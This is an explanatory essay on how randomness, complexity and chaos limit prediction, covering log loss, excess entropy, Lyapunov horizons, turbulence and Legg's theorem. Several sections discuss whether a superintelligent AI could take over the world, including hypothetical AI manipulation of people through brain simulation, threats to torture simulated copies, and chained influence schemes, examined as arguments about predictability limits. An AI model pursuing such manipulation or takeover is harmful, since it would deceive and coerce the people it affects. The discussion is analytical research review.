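# How an environment's complexity limits prediction, and when those limits matter

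## What limits how well anything can be predicted

Prediction means assigning probabilities to things nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the next word of a sentence, or a rival's next move. A learner is anything that makes predictions, and its environment is whatever produces the observations, which can include other learners.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. Real learners fall well short of this because their instruments miss most of what is going on, some processes may be fundamentally random, and every brain and computer has finite memory and time. Information theory, statistics and the physics of chaos each describe part of how these limits make predictions less accurate. Together they help us tell which forecasts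 more work could improve. People also use these results to argue about how far an artificial intelligence much more intelligent than humans could outperform them.

### A ceiling belongs to a question

The ceiling is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach, and the headroom is the gap between the ceiling and a given predictor's accuracy. Both are defined only for a specific target, score, lead time and set of measurements, not for "the weather" or "a human life" in general. Changing any of these four can move the ceiling.

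Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, give examples from social science of how predictability depends on what is being predicted. Whether a person will have a child and when they will have one involve different amounts of randomness. A person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than their vote three elections from now.

The dependence on measurements is easy to overlook because textbooks call the error at the ceiling "irreducible", a word that Yan and Rahal think is misleading. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines irreducible error relative to the features available, meaning the inputs that a prediction may use, so adding a feature can shrink it. If a model does much worse than the best possible rule for its inputs, a better model could predict much more accurately from the same inputs, but if it already comes close, only new inputs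 will help much.

### The floor under a forecaster's losses

If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and each toss is independent, the strategy that guesses correctly most often is to call heads every time, which is right 80% of the time. Someone who tries to imitate the coin by calling heads on a random 80% of tosses is right only 68% of the time.

Log loss, unlike hit rate, takes into account how confident the forecaster was. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a forecaster who puts 80% on heads loses 0.32 bits when heads comes up and 2.32 bits when tails does, an average of 0.72 bits per toss.

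No other forecast does better on average, and the proof is short. Write p(x) for the true probability of outcome x and q(x) for the forecaster's. Then

expected log loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The second step only adds and subtracts the same quantity. The first term on the right is the entropy, which depends only on the coin. The last term is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It equals −Σ p ln(q/p). It is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is zero. The relative entropy is zero only when the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right.

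This coin lands heads 80% of the time, so its entropy is 0.72 bits, which is the lowest average log loss a forecaster can achieve. A forecaster who gives heads a 60% chance adds 0.13 bits, for a total of about 0.85. One who says 95% has a total of 0.92, so overconfidence can increase the loss more than underconfidence. Both would call heads every time if asked for a plain guess and would reach the maximum accuracy of 80%, even though better probabilities would reduce their log loss.

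*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the same split for all proper scores, which are scores that reward honest probabilities. Under squared error, the floor is the variance of the outcome and the penalty is the squared bias, so the 60% forecaster's expected loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* expresses the headroom as the ratio of the improvement achieved to the improvement achievable. In log loss, where a fifty-fifty guess scores 1 bit, the 60% forecaster has achieved about 53% of the possible improvement over that guess.

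### More information lowers the floor

Suppose a camera films the coin in the air and reports heads or tails before it lands, and the report is right 90% of the time whichever side comes up. The chance of heads is 97% after a report of heads and 31% after a report of tails. A forecaster who uses those two figures can guess right 90% of the time and averages 0.36 bits, half the floor without the camera, even though the coin has not changed.

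Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, sets out the general rule, which goes back to work on climate predictability. The expected log loss of any forecast based on a set of measurements equals the entropy that remains given those measurements, plus the average relative entropy. The most the measurements can reduce the expected log loss is their mutual information with the outcome, the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the camera, this is 0.36 bits.

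A worse camera, right only 70% of the time, lowers the minimum log loss to about 0.65 bits but leaves the best hit rate at 80%, because heads remains the better bet even when the camera reports tails. Whether the camera is worth having therefore depends on which score is used.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) divides a forecaster's expected score into the uncertainty of the outcome, minus resolution (how much the forecasts sort cases that turn out differently), plus a penalty for poor reliability (how far the stated probabilities depart from observed frequencies). A forecaster can improve reliability by being honest about the probabilities, but improving resolution takes information. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, someone who gives heads an 80% chance before every toss is perfectly reliable but has no resolution. A camera filming each toss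 adds resolution by providing information that helps distinguish the tosses that will land heads from those that won't.

English text shows the same effect in real data. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of a passage, and took the results to mean that context beyond about 100 characters helped little. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran the same test on four language models, which give a probability for every possible next piece of text. On a large collection of web pages, the log loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context. A model's log loss is only an upper bound on the floor, but simple counts that used no model also showed weak dependence between characters thousands of places apart. On poems, the loss seemed to level off. When the researchers followed one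 model through its training, its performance on short contexts settled early while its use of long contexts kept improving slowly, so some of what looks like a limit of the text early in training is room for the model to improve.

Longer lead times usually raise the floor on prediction error, though not always steadily. Catt analyzes a model series with a twelve-step seasonal cycle, using only the latest value to predict later ones. The largest possible gain over forecasting from long-run frequencies is 0.14 nats one step ahead (a nat is about 1.44 bits), almost nothing six steps ahead, and about half a nat twelve steps ahead, when the season repeats.

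### Five things that go by the name of complexity

The complexity that makes an environment hard to predict can refer to at least five properties: randomness, length of description, the memory needed for good prediction, the computation required, and sensitivity to the starting state. These properties constrain a learner in different ways.

Randomness limits how well a stream of observations can be predicted. The limit is set by the entropy rate, the average unpredictability of the next observation given all earlier ones. A fair coin, for example, has an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss. Without a new measurement, no predictor can do better on average than the entropy rate allows, however intelligent it is.

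The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby point out in *Predictability, complexity and learning* that a random string is complex in this sense, even though the process behind it may be very simple. For example, a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, but a single line of code can simulate the coin.

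If that record is repeated forever, the resulting sequence has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits. A learner seeing it for the first time gets roughly half of the first million symbols wrong, then makes no more mistakes once it has recognised the repeat. Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that one short program can learn every sequence of this type, however long the repeated block. The million bits determine how much the learner has to see and store, but its eventual error rate is still zero.

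In some environments, the past helps only partly in predicting the future. *Synchronizing to the Environment* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) measures how much it helps using excess entropy. This is calculated by estimating how random the next symbol looks to a learner that knows only the statistics of blocks of a given length, subtracting the true entropy rate, and adding up the differences over all lengths. The total equals the information that the whole past carries about the whole future. The paper also describes it as the "cost of amnesia", the extra surprise a learner faces if it loses its place. A longer companion paper, *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, calculates excess entropy for several simple sources.

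| Source | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| Coin with 70% heads | 0.88 | 0 |
| A block of 16 symbols, repeating | 0 | 4 |
| Random bits, but never two 0s in a row | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Random bits, but 1s come only in even-length runs | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ | 0.67 | 2 |

The last three sources have the same floor, two thirds of a bit per symbol, but differ greatly in what a learner needs to reach it. In the last source, one symbol in three can be predicted with certainty, but only by a learner that remembers the previous two symbols and knows where it is in the triple. A learner that ignores such structure mistakes it for noise. For example, if it estimates the randomness of the repeating block by dividing the entropy of 16 symbols by 16, it gets a quarter of a bit per symbol, even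 though the sequence has no randomness.

Excess entropy applies to a learner who already knows the statistics of the source. For the million-entry table it is only about 20 bits, enough to mark the current place, because the table itself counts as known. Bialek and colleagues studied the case where the learner still has to learn the rules. They simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each spin pointing up or down, and read each chain as a string of binary digits. The coupling between neighbours had a constant strength in the first chain and changed strength every 400,000 spins in the second. The third had many changing couplings that reached over long distances. Entropy grew in proportion to length in all three, but the information that the past gave about the future stayed constant in the first chain. It grew logarithmically in the second, where there was one number to keep learning,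 and as a power of the length in the third, where longer observation kept revealing weaker couplings.

Even excess entropy can understate the memory that a predictor needs. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a source with three hidden states and two visible symbols whose excess entropy is only 0.15 bits. Each 1 reveals the hidden state. Each 0 after that changes the chance that the next symbol is a 1, which is 1/4 after one 0, 1/3 after two, and 3/8 after three. An optimal predictor must therefore count the 0s since the last 1, and because the count has no upper limit, it needs infinitely many internal states. A predictor that stopped counting at ten would predict almost as well. Statistical complexity, the usual measure of this memory, is the amount of information about the past that optimal prediction requires. According to the survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex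 Systems Science*, it is never smaller than the excess entropy, and it is low for both highly disordered and trivially ordered systems.

All these quantities are defined for a learner with unlimited computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Among programs that finish within a set time, they pick the one with the smallest sum of its own length and its expected log loss on the data. That program's expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to a learner with that time limit. Its length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure such a learner can extract. A sequence generated by a short program can therefore look like pure noise to every learner within the time limit, as cryptographic pseudorandom numbers are designed to do.

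Limited computing time also changes what is worth learning. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. A learner with unlimited time can predict the grid by running the rules, but one with less time does better to learn the recurring shapes that travel across the grid and how they interact. Its model may therefore contain more structure than the rules that generated the data.

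In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, at a rate given by the Lyapunov exponent. The system may follow simple, deterministic rules and be easy to predict a moment ahead, but the best achievable accuracy falls as the lead time lengthens, at a pace that depends on how precisely the starting state was measured. According to the review *Predictability*, the exponent describes only the growth of very small errors and usually does not determine the limits of prediction in real situations. According to *Beyond Lyapunov* (2010), entropy and algorithmic complexity measure how unpredictable a system is, which need not match how hard it is to model from observations.

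### Four views of what the limits imply

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos amplifies even atomic-scale uncertainty, so there are some tasks that even an arbitrarily intelligent machine could not do well.

Legg shows that a prediction program that can learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited time and data. This means no simple program can be a powerful general predictor.

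Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, and that past some horizon the most sophisticated analysis predicts no better than rules of thumb. They expect AI's main advantage to be in short-term work, and think that people equipped with short-term AI tools could compete with a machine that makes long-term plans.

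The fourth view is that agents can act well without predicting far ahead. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable agent makes plans that don't depend on unpredictable things and avoids situations it could not control. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligent machine could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

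Much of the disagreement is about how close people already are to the limit of what can be predicted in the areas that matter, and whether a general learner needs its knowledge built in from the start or can learn it as it goes. There is also disagreement about whether a limit on prediction also limits what an agent can achieve, particularly when the agent only has to do better than rivals who face the same limit.

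## The view that chaos caps every intelligence

The intellect Laplace imagined had to know the exact state of the world and be vast enough to work out what followed. He thought astronomy gave people a faint idea of such a mind, but that they would always remain infinitely far from it. If the world is that predictable, a mind could keep improving at any task just by becoming more intelligent.

Heninger and Johnson, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, question that conclusion. They define a superintelligence as a mind whose computing power, memory and reasoning ability are limited only by the laws of physics, so anything it cannot do is beyond every lesser mind too. A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, which leaves no room for a machine to do better. Chess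 left plenty of room, and machines have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, and Heninger and Johnson argue that no machine could either. They think some of the tasks people care about most resemble pinball.

Their argument depends on Laplace's demand for exact knowledge. Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* says that until the 19th century, physicists assumed rough knowledge of the starting state would give rough knowledge of the outcome, and that the motion of planets and comets gave them little reason to doubt it. That assumption fails in a chaotic system. Some error is always present because instruments record a limited number of digits, computers round their results and outside influences disturb the system. People can reduce those errors, but the thermal jitter of molecules and quantum effects remain, and chaos magnifies them until they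 affect the outcome.

### How much time precision buys

Let δ₀ be the error in the starting state and λ the Lyapunov exponent. As Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the predictability horizon:

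T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, measuring the initial state ten times more precisely adds about 3.3 days to the horizon, a thousand times more precisely adds about 10 days, and a million times adds about 20. A more intelligent forecaster needs the same gain in precision for each extra day, because the error growth rate λ is a property of the environment.

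The exponent is a long-run average, but how fast a particular error grows depends on where the system starts. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1963 model, which has three equations. A small ring of possible starting states does not grow at all from one region of the model, but from another it spreads so widely that prediction becomes impossible. A forecaster can often tell the two situations apart by running the model from many slightly different starts.

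The formula holds only while both δ₀ and Δ are small compared with the system's overall motion. A small enough starting error gives a prediction horizon of any length, so the formula limits how far ahead one can predict only if something prevents the starting error from being reduced below a certain size.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a post for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) uses pinball to show how soon atomic-scale errors matter. The idealised table has three round disks of radius R at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of width L between them. The ball moves in straight lines at constant speed and loses no energy when it bounces.

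Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance db apart. If the first path is off-centre by a distance b, the ball hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. On the second path the angle differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Bouncing doubles that difference, so the two paths now diverge at an angle of 2dθ. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the distance between them is at least

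2L dθ = (2L/R) × db/cos θ ≥ (2L/R) db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk could miss it. The real prediction horizon would be even shorter, because the calculation uses the narrowest gap and ignores errors in the ball's direction.

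The same arithmetic gives the precision needed for any number of bounces. Predicting four bounces to within 2 cm requires a starting error of no more than about 0.03 mm. Eight bounces require 50 nanometres, and twelve require slightly less than the width of an atom. Heninger accepts that better cameras and machining might let a superintelligence beat people at predicting eight bounces. Beyond that, making the launch a thousand times more precise extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

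Heninger says nobody could locate the ball more precisely than an atom's width, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the velocity less certain as the position becomes more certain. This overstates the quantum limit for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle would allow an initial error about ten million times smaller. But that would add only about ten predictable bounces, so the argument still holds with a somewhat higher limit. A full quantum calculation does not help either. It describes the ball as a wave packet, a small region where the ball is likely to be, and the packet widens at the same rate as the ordinary error until the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

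This limit applies to predicting a ball that nobody touches, not to how well someone can play pinball. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that a calculation about an idealised table with no player shows nothing about how good a player could become. Heninger's own account of professional play supports the objection, since it describes experts catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board.

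### A horizon that no precision can extend

Pinball has a soft horizon, meaning we can always predict another bounce by reducing the starting error enough. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that some fluids have a hard one. Two states that differ by a small error would become as different as two states chosen at random within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Valadão and colleagues point out that this contradicts the logarithmic formula. A hard horizon would also strengthen the case against superintelligence, because better instruments would eventually help no more than a better mind.

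The difference arises because small motions change faster than large ones. A storm contains clouds, clouds contain eddies, and those eddies contain smaller and quicker eddies. An error in the smallest eddies soon makes them completely wrong. They disturb the eddies twice their size, which take a little longer to go wrong, and the error keeps climbing until it reaches the storm. The horizon for the storm is the sum of all these delays. If each halving of size multiplies the delay by a constant factor r below 1, the sum is a geometric series:

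T = τ + rτ + r²τ + r³τ + … = τ/(1 − r),

where τ is the longest delay. Observing and simulating ever smaller eddies adds more terms to the series, but the total never exceeds τ/(1 − r).

Palmer gives an example with r = 1/2. Suppose a weather model predicts storms seven days ahead, and its only flaw is that it treats the air inside each grid box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes adds three and a half days, and halving it again adds less than two. Even infinitely many halvings would only extend the horizon to 14 days.

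The series' convergence depends on the energy spectrum, which gives the energy of motion at each eddy size. Let k be the inverse of an eddy's size, and suppose the energy density E(k) is proportional to k^(−p). In *Atmospheric predictability*, Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) derive the delay from its units. The only way to combine k and E(k) into a time is (k³E(k))^(−1/2), so the delay varies as k^(−(3−p)/2). Halving an eddy's size doubles k, so r is 2^(−(3−p)/2).

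| Exponent p of the energy spectrum | Factor r for each halving of size | Horizon, as a multiple of the longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5/3 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 7/3 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1 | no finite limit |

In the atmosphere, p is about 5/3 at the scales that determine how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Lorenz's model gave a prediction horizon of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

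Lorenz extrapolated from shallower spectra to infer that when p is 3, every delay is equally long. The series would then not converge, so reducing the error could extend the horizon indefinitely. When Leung and colleagues reran his model with p = 3, the delays corresponded to an r of about 0.97. Direct simulations of two-dimensional flow, with a spectrum close to p = 3, gave about 0.85. Both values imply a finite horizon, and the researchers did not explain the disagreement with Lorenz.

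Lorenz's limit also appears to conflict with a theorem about two-dimensional flow with viscosity (internal friction). Under the theorem, the error at any later time is at most the starting error multiplied by a number that does not depend on the starting error. A small enough starting error should therefore allow prediction to any horizon. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by examining the size of the multiplier. When p is below 3, the multiplier grows exponentially as the model includes finer eddies, and it stops growing only at the scale where viscosity smooths the flow. The grids of atmospheric models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude coarser than that scale, so the horizon is finite in practice even where the equations allow unlimited prediction.

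At the viscous scale the logarithmic formula applies again, but the precision it requires is unattainable. In a wind of 10 metres per second, eddies a kilometre wide turn over in about 100 seconds. By the estimates of Valadão and colleagues, the smallest errors grow by a factor of e about 30,000 times in those 100 seconds. To keep the error below the speed of the smallest eddies for that long, the starting error would have to be about 10^13,700 times smaller than that speed.

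Thermal noise rules out anything like this precision, and it may produce Lorenz's effect by itself. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) describes simulations in which copies of a simplified flow start from exactly the same state and differ only in their thermal noise. The copies separate first at the smallest scales, and the differences then spread to larger scales until the copies disagree at every scale. In the limiting case, which physicists call spontaneous stochasticity, the outcome stays random even as the noise shrinks towards zero, because the flow gains smaller and faster eddies that amplify the remaining noise. According to *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* (2026), the weak noise in real flows can also create substantial uncertainty on time scales that matter.

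The evidence for real fluids is less direct. Eyink and Goldenfeld's *Beyond chaos* (2025) reports that exactly solvable models and simulations show spontaneous stochasticity in the paths of particles carried by turbulence, but nobody has yet observed its immediate effects in a laboratory. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) notes that nobody had tested for it in the full three-dimensional equations of fluid flow, even numerically.

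Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether the hard horizon was a strict mathematical property of those equations, and linked the question to an unsolved prize problem about whether their solutions stay smooth. OpenAI solved the prize problem in September 2026 by proving that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical applications may be years away, if they come at all. The proof does not establish how quickly errors grow in ordinary turbulent air.

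Some researchers also doubt that small-scale errors are the main obstacle. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined groups of forecasts for two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that large-scale errors may often limit such forecasts. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further, using equations for two-dimensional flow without viscosity to argue that interactions among many scales can make the largest motions more predictable.

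### What chaos leaves predictable

A forecaster can still know how often things happen past the horizon. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but decades of records give a good estimate of the chance. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simpler chaotic systems are predictable in this way, and that a superintelligence could work them out better than people can. It could also generate realistic examples of what might happen without knowing which one will happen.

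Coarse-graining often works for the same reason. The path of a single gas molecule soon becomes unpredictable, but the temperature and pressure of the gas stay steady because they are averages over a vast number of molecules.

Two kinds of chaos make even the statistics unreliable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably, so a long record of the past may not describe the future well. A system with multistable chaos can settle into several different patterns of motion, each with its own statistics, and a small error about its starting state can lead a forecaster to expect the wrong pattern. Heninger and Johnson note that a few regularities, such as the energy spectra of fluids, sometimes survive even then, and that a superintelligence might find others, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has erased.

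How much chaos limits forecasts also depends on how fast errors grow. Slow convection in the Earth's mantle, which drives earthquakes and volcanoes, may be chaotic, but AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting it take 100,000 years or more to grow. Chaos in the mantle therefore does not limit any forecast that people would care about. Earthquakes are hard to predict because the inside of a fault is hard to measure and rock breaks quickly. AI Impacts also acknowledges that many important systems have too many variables for anyone to prove that they are chaotic, and that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant.

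### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson's most disputed step is to extend the argument from fluids and pinballs to people. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), written mainly by the pair, argues that some aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, in some cases even less than a second ahead. It rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general, since people plainly can predict some of it long in advance.

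Their best evidence comes from small groups of cells. In coupled neurons from a guinea pig's brainstem, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In experiments with a flashing light, salamander and human retinas followed a textbook route into chaos as the flashes sped up. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. Activity in a rabbit's olfactory bulb, by contrast, is normally chaotic and becomes regular when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

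The evidence is much weaker for the whole brain. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or noise. The clearest case is an epileptic seizure, during which uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring the brain a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only 6 to 10 seconds. But the brain's dynamics are simpler during a seizure than during normal activity, so the figure may not apply to someone deciding what to say.

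The argument also requires errors to grow at every scale, from molecules to cells to the whole brain, so that atomic noise can alter behaviour. If one scale were stable, the noise below it would average out. Computers have such a scale by design, since their circuits hold each bit at 0 or 1 despite the jitter of their atoms. Heninger and Johnson found that both chaotic and stable behaviour seem possible at almost every scale in the brain. They think it likely that errors grow at every scale in some part of the brain in some circumstances, but admit that this is hard to show. There is good evidence that birds use a quantum effect to sense magnetic fields, but Heninger and Johnson know of nothing comparable in the human brain.

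Some parts of the nervous system are extremely regular. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) describes the roughly 40,000 neurons that control the heart, which can keep a transplanted heart beating for a decade or more without rewiring to the new body. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes a hypothesis that would allow for both regular and chaotic behaviour. It holds that the brain works best at the boundary between order and disorder, since too much order resembles a seizure and too much disorder resembles sedation.

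Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos does something useful in the brain, because evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, describes a computational analysis in which chaotic dynamics could help brains calculate probabilities. Heninger and Johnson argue that if chaos is essential to some human skill, that skill might be hard for a computer to match. Critics reply that if chaos contributes only unpredictability, a random number generator could take its place.

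### Simulating and manipulating people

If brains are chaotic in the way Heninger and Johnson suspect, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. They compare this with weather forecasting, where a detailed model eventually does worse than historical averages. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of a person might likewise predict that person less well than ordinary rules of thumb.

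Chaos would also make a brain harder to simulate. AI Impacts has collected estimates of the computing power needed, which range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, depending largely on how much detail the simulation must include. If single neurons are chaotic in ways that affect behaviour, a model that treats neurons as simple units leaves out something important. If proteins amplify still smaller errors, the model has to simulate atoms, and even then it would give only probabilities.

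On this view, several imagined ways of manipulating people would be unreliable. A machine might try thousands of sentences on a simulated listener and then say the most effective one to the real person, but this fails if the simulation and the person soon diverge. Images or phrases designed to trigger a precise response would be unreliable too. A threat to torture simulated copies of someone would have the same problem, because it works only if the copies are good enough for the person to wonder whether they are a copy. Heninger and Johnson are most dismissive of stories in which a machine changes somebody's tone of voice and sets off a long chain of events that lets it take over the world. They argue that the chain would run into an unpredictable system somewhere along the way.

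These arguments are much stronger against exact prediction than against useful prediction. A simulated brain that diverges from its original might still behave like a person with the same abilities and habits. Heninger and Johnson allow that one could perhaps generate humanlike behaviour from the right probabilities, though they warn that the probabilities might also shift chaotically. An AI system also does not have to copy a brain to be capable, and the agents that solved the fluid-flow problem did not copy one.

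The objection to the claim about manipulation is that people already manipulate one another without forecasting anyone's exact thoughts. A fraudster who writes to ten thousand people needs to know roughly what share will pay and which wording raises that share, but not who will pay or what each recipient will think on reading the letter. Response rates are statistics, which often remain predictable even in a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson give similar reasons why much behaviour is predictable. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or their chaos may have steady statistics. They add that people can use their own brains as a model of somebody else's.

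Chaos might do more to limit how long an influence lasts. If small disturbances keep pushing a person's thoughts off course, a manipulator may have to keep intervening, and someone who gets away could recover. To find out how high the ceiling on persuasion is, Heninger and Johnson proposed looking at the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved. They had not done so, but they guess the ceiling is fairly low.

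*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the general argument would also show that humans cannot make plans. Heninger and Johnson's conclusion is more modest than this objection suggests. They doubt that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and because intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

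## The view that a general predictor must itself be complex

Chaos limits even forecasters who know the rules of their environment. A learner usually has to work out those rules from its observations, starting with whatever knowledge its program contains. Legg's argument is about that starting knowledge. It responds to the hope that a general predictor could be simple. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, raised that hope in 1964 with a predictor that takes only a few lines to define and can learn any environment a program could simulate.

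### A predictor that bets on every program

Solomonoff's predictor treats every environment that a program can simulate as a possible source of the data. Each environment starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so ten extra bits cut the starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. The predictor takes a weighted average of the forecasts from all the environments, and after each observation it shifts weight towards those that predicted it well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations.

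A short proof shows how well this works. Let x be the observations so far, μ(x) the probability that the true environment gives them, and ξ(x) the probability that the predictor gives them. Since ξ(x) is a sum with no negative terms, it is at least as large as the true environment's own term:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

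The left side is the predictor's total log loss. The first term on the right is the total loss of a forecaster who knew the true environment from the start. Not knowing the environment therefore adds at most K(μ) bits to the total loss, however long the observations continue. If a 300-bit program can simulate the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the predictor's average loss over a million tosses exceeds the 0.72-bit floor by at most 0.0003 bits.

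In an environment with no randomness, the same bound limits the number of mistakes. Suppose each symbol is 0 or 1 and the predictor guesses the likelier one. When it guesses wrong, it has given the actual symbol a probability of at most a half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. It therefore makes at most K mistakes. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of the sequence's complexity. But as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, the bound does not show when the mistakes will come.

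K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that amount can be large. For any complicated string, someone could design a language in which that string has a complexity of one bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* assumes a "natural" language that isn't designed to favour particular strings this way, but acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

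No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Averaging over all programs would require determining which ones will keep producing output and which will run forever without producing any more, and no general method can do this. The predictor can also be shown to be uncomputable by contradiction, and that proof leads to Legg's theorem. If a program could compute the predictor's forecasts, a slightly longer program could output whichever symbol the predictor rated less likely at each step. That sequence would have finite complexity, so the predictor could make only finitely many mistakes on it, but it would be wrong at every step.

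### The sequence that always does the opposite

Legg asked whether any computable predictor could come close to Solomonoff's. In Legg's definition, a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and always finishes with a guess at the next symbol. It learns a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are correct. The definition puts no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data.

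For any such predictor p, we can build an infinite sequence that p gets wrong at every symbol. The first symbol is the opposite of p's first guess, and each later symbol is the opposite of p's guess after seeing all the symbols before it.

A program can generate this sequence by running p and flipping each answer. It needs only a copy of p and a fixed set of extra instructions of length c. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c.

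Now suppose p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It does not learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. This gives n < K(p) + c, or

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns everything up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n itself.

An opposite sequence can be very simple. Suppose the rule is "predict the majority so far", with a guess of 0 when the counts are tied. The rule starts by guessing 0, so the first symbol is 1. The majority is now 1, so the rule guesses 1 and the second symbol is 0. The counts are tied again, and the cycle repeats. The opposite sequence is therefore 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on, which is easy to continue, but the majority rule gets every symbol wrong.

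A second rule, "predict the opposite of the last symbol", learns that sequence. But if its first guess is also 0, its own opposite sequence is an endless run of 1s, which the majority rule learns after one mistake. A combined rule could follow whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes, using the majority rule when they are tied. It learns both sequences, but its own opposite sequence starts 1, 0, 0 and then alternates between three 1s and three 0s forever. Each improvement makes the predictor longer and leaves another simple sequence it can never learn.

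Randomizing the predictor's guesses does not help much. A program can simulate the predictor closely enough to estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, then output that symbol, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

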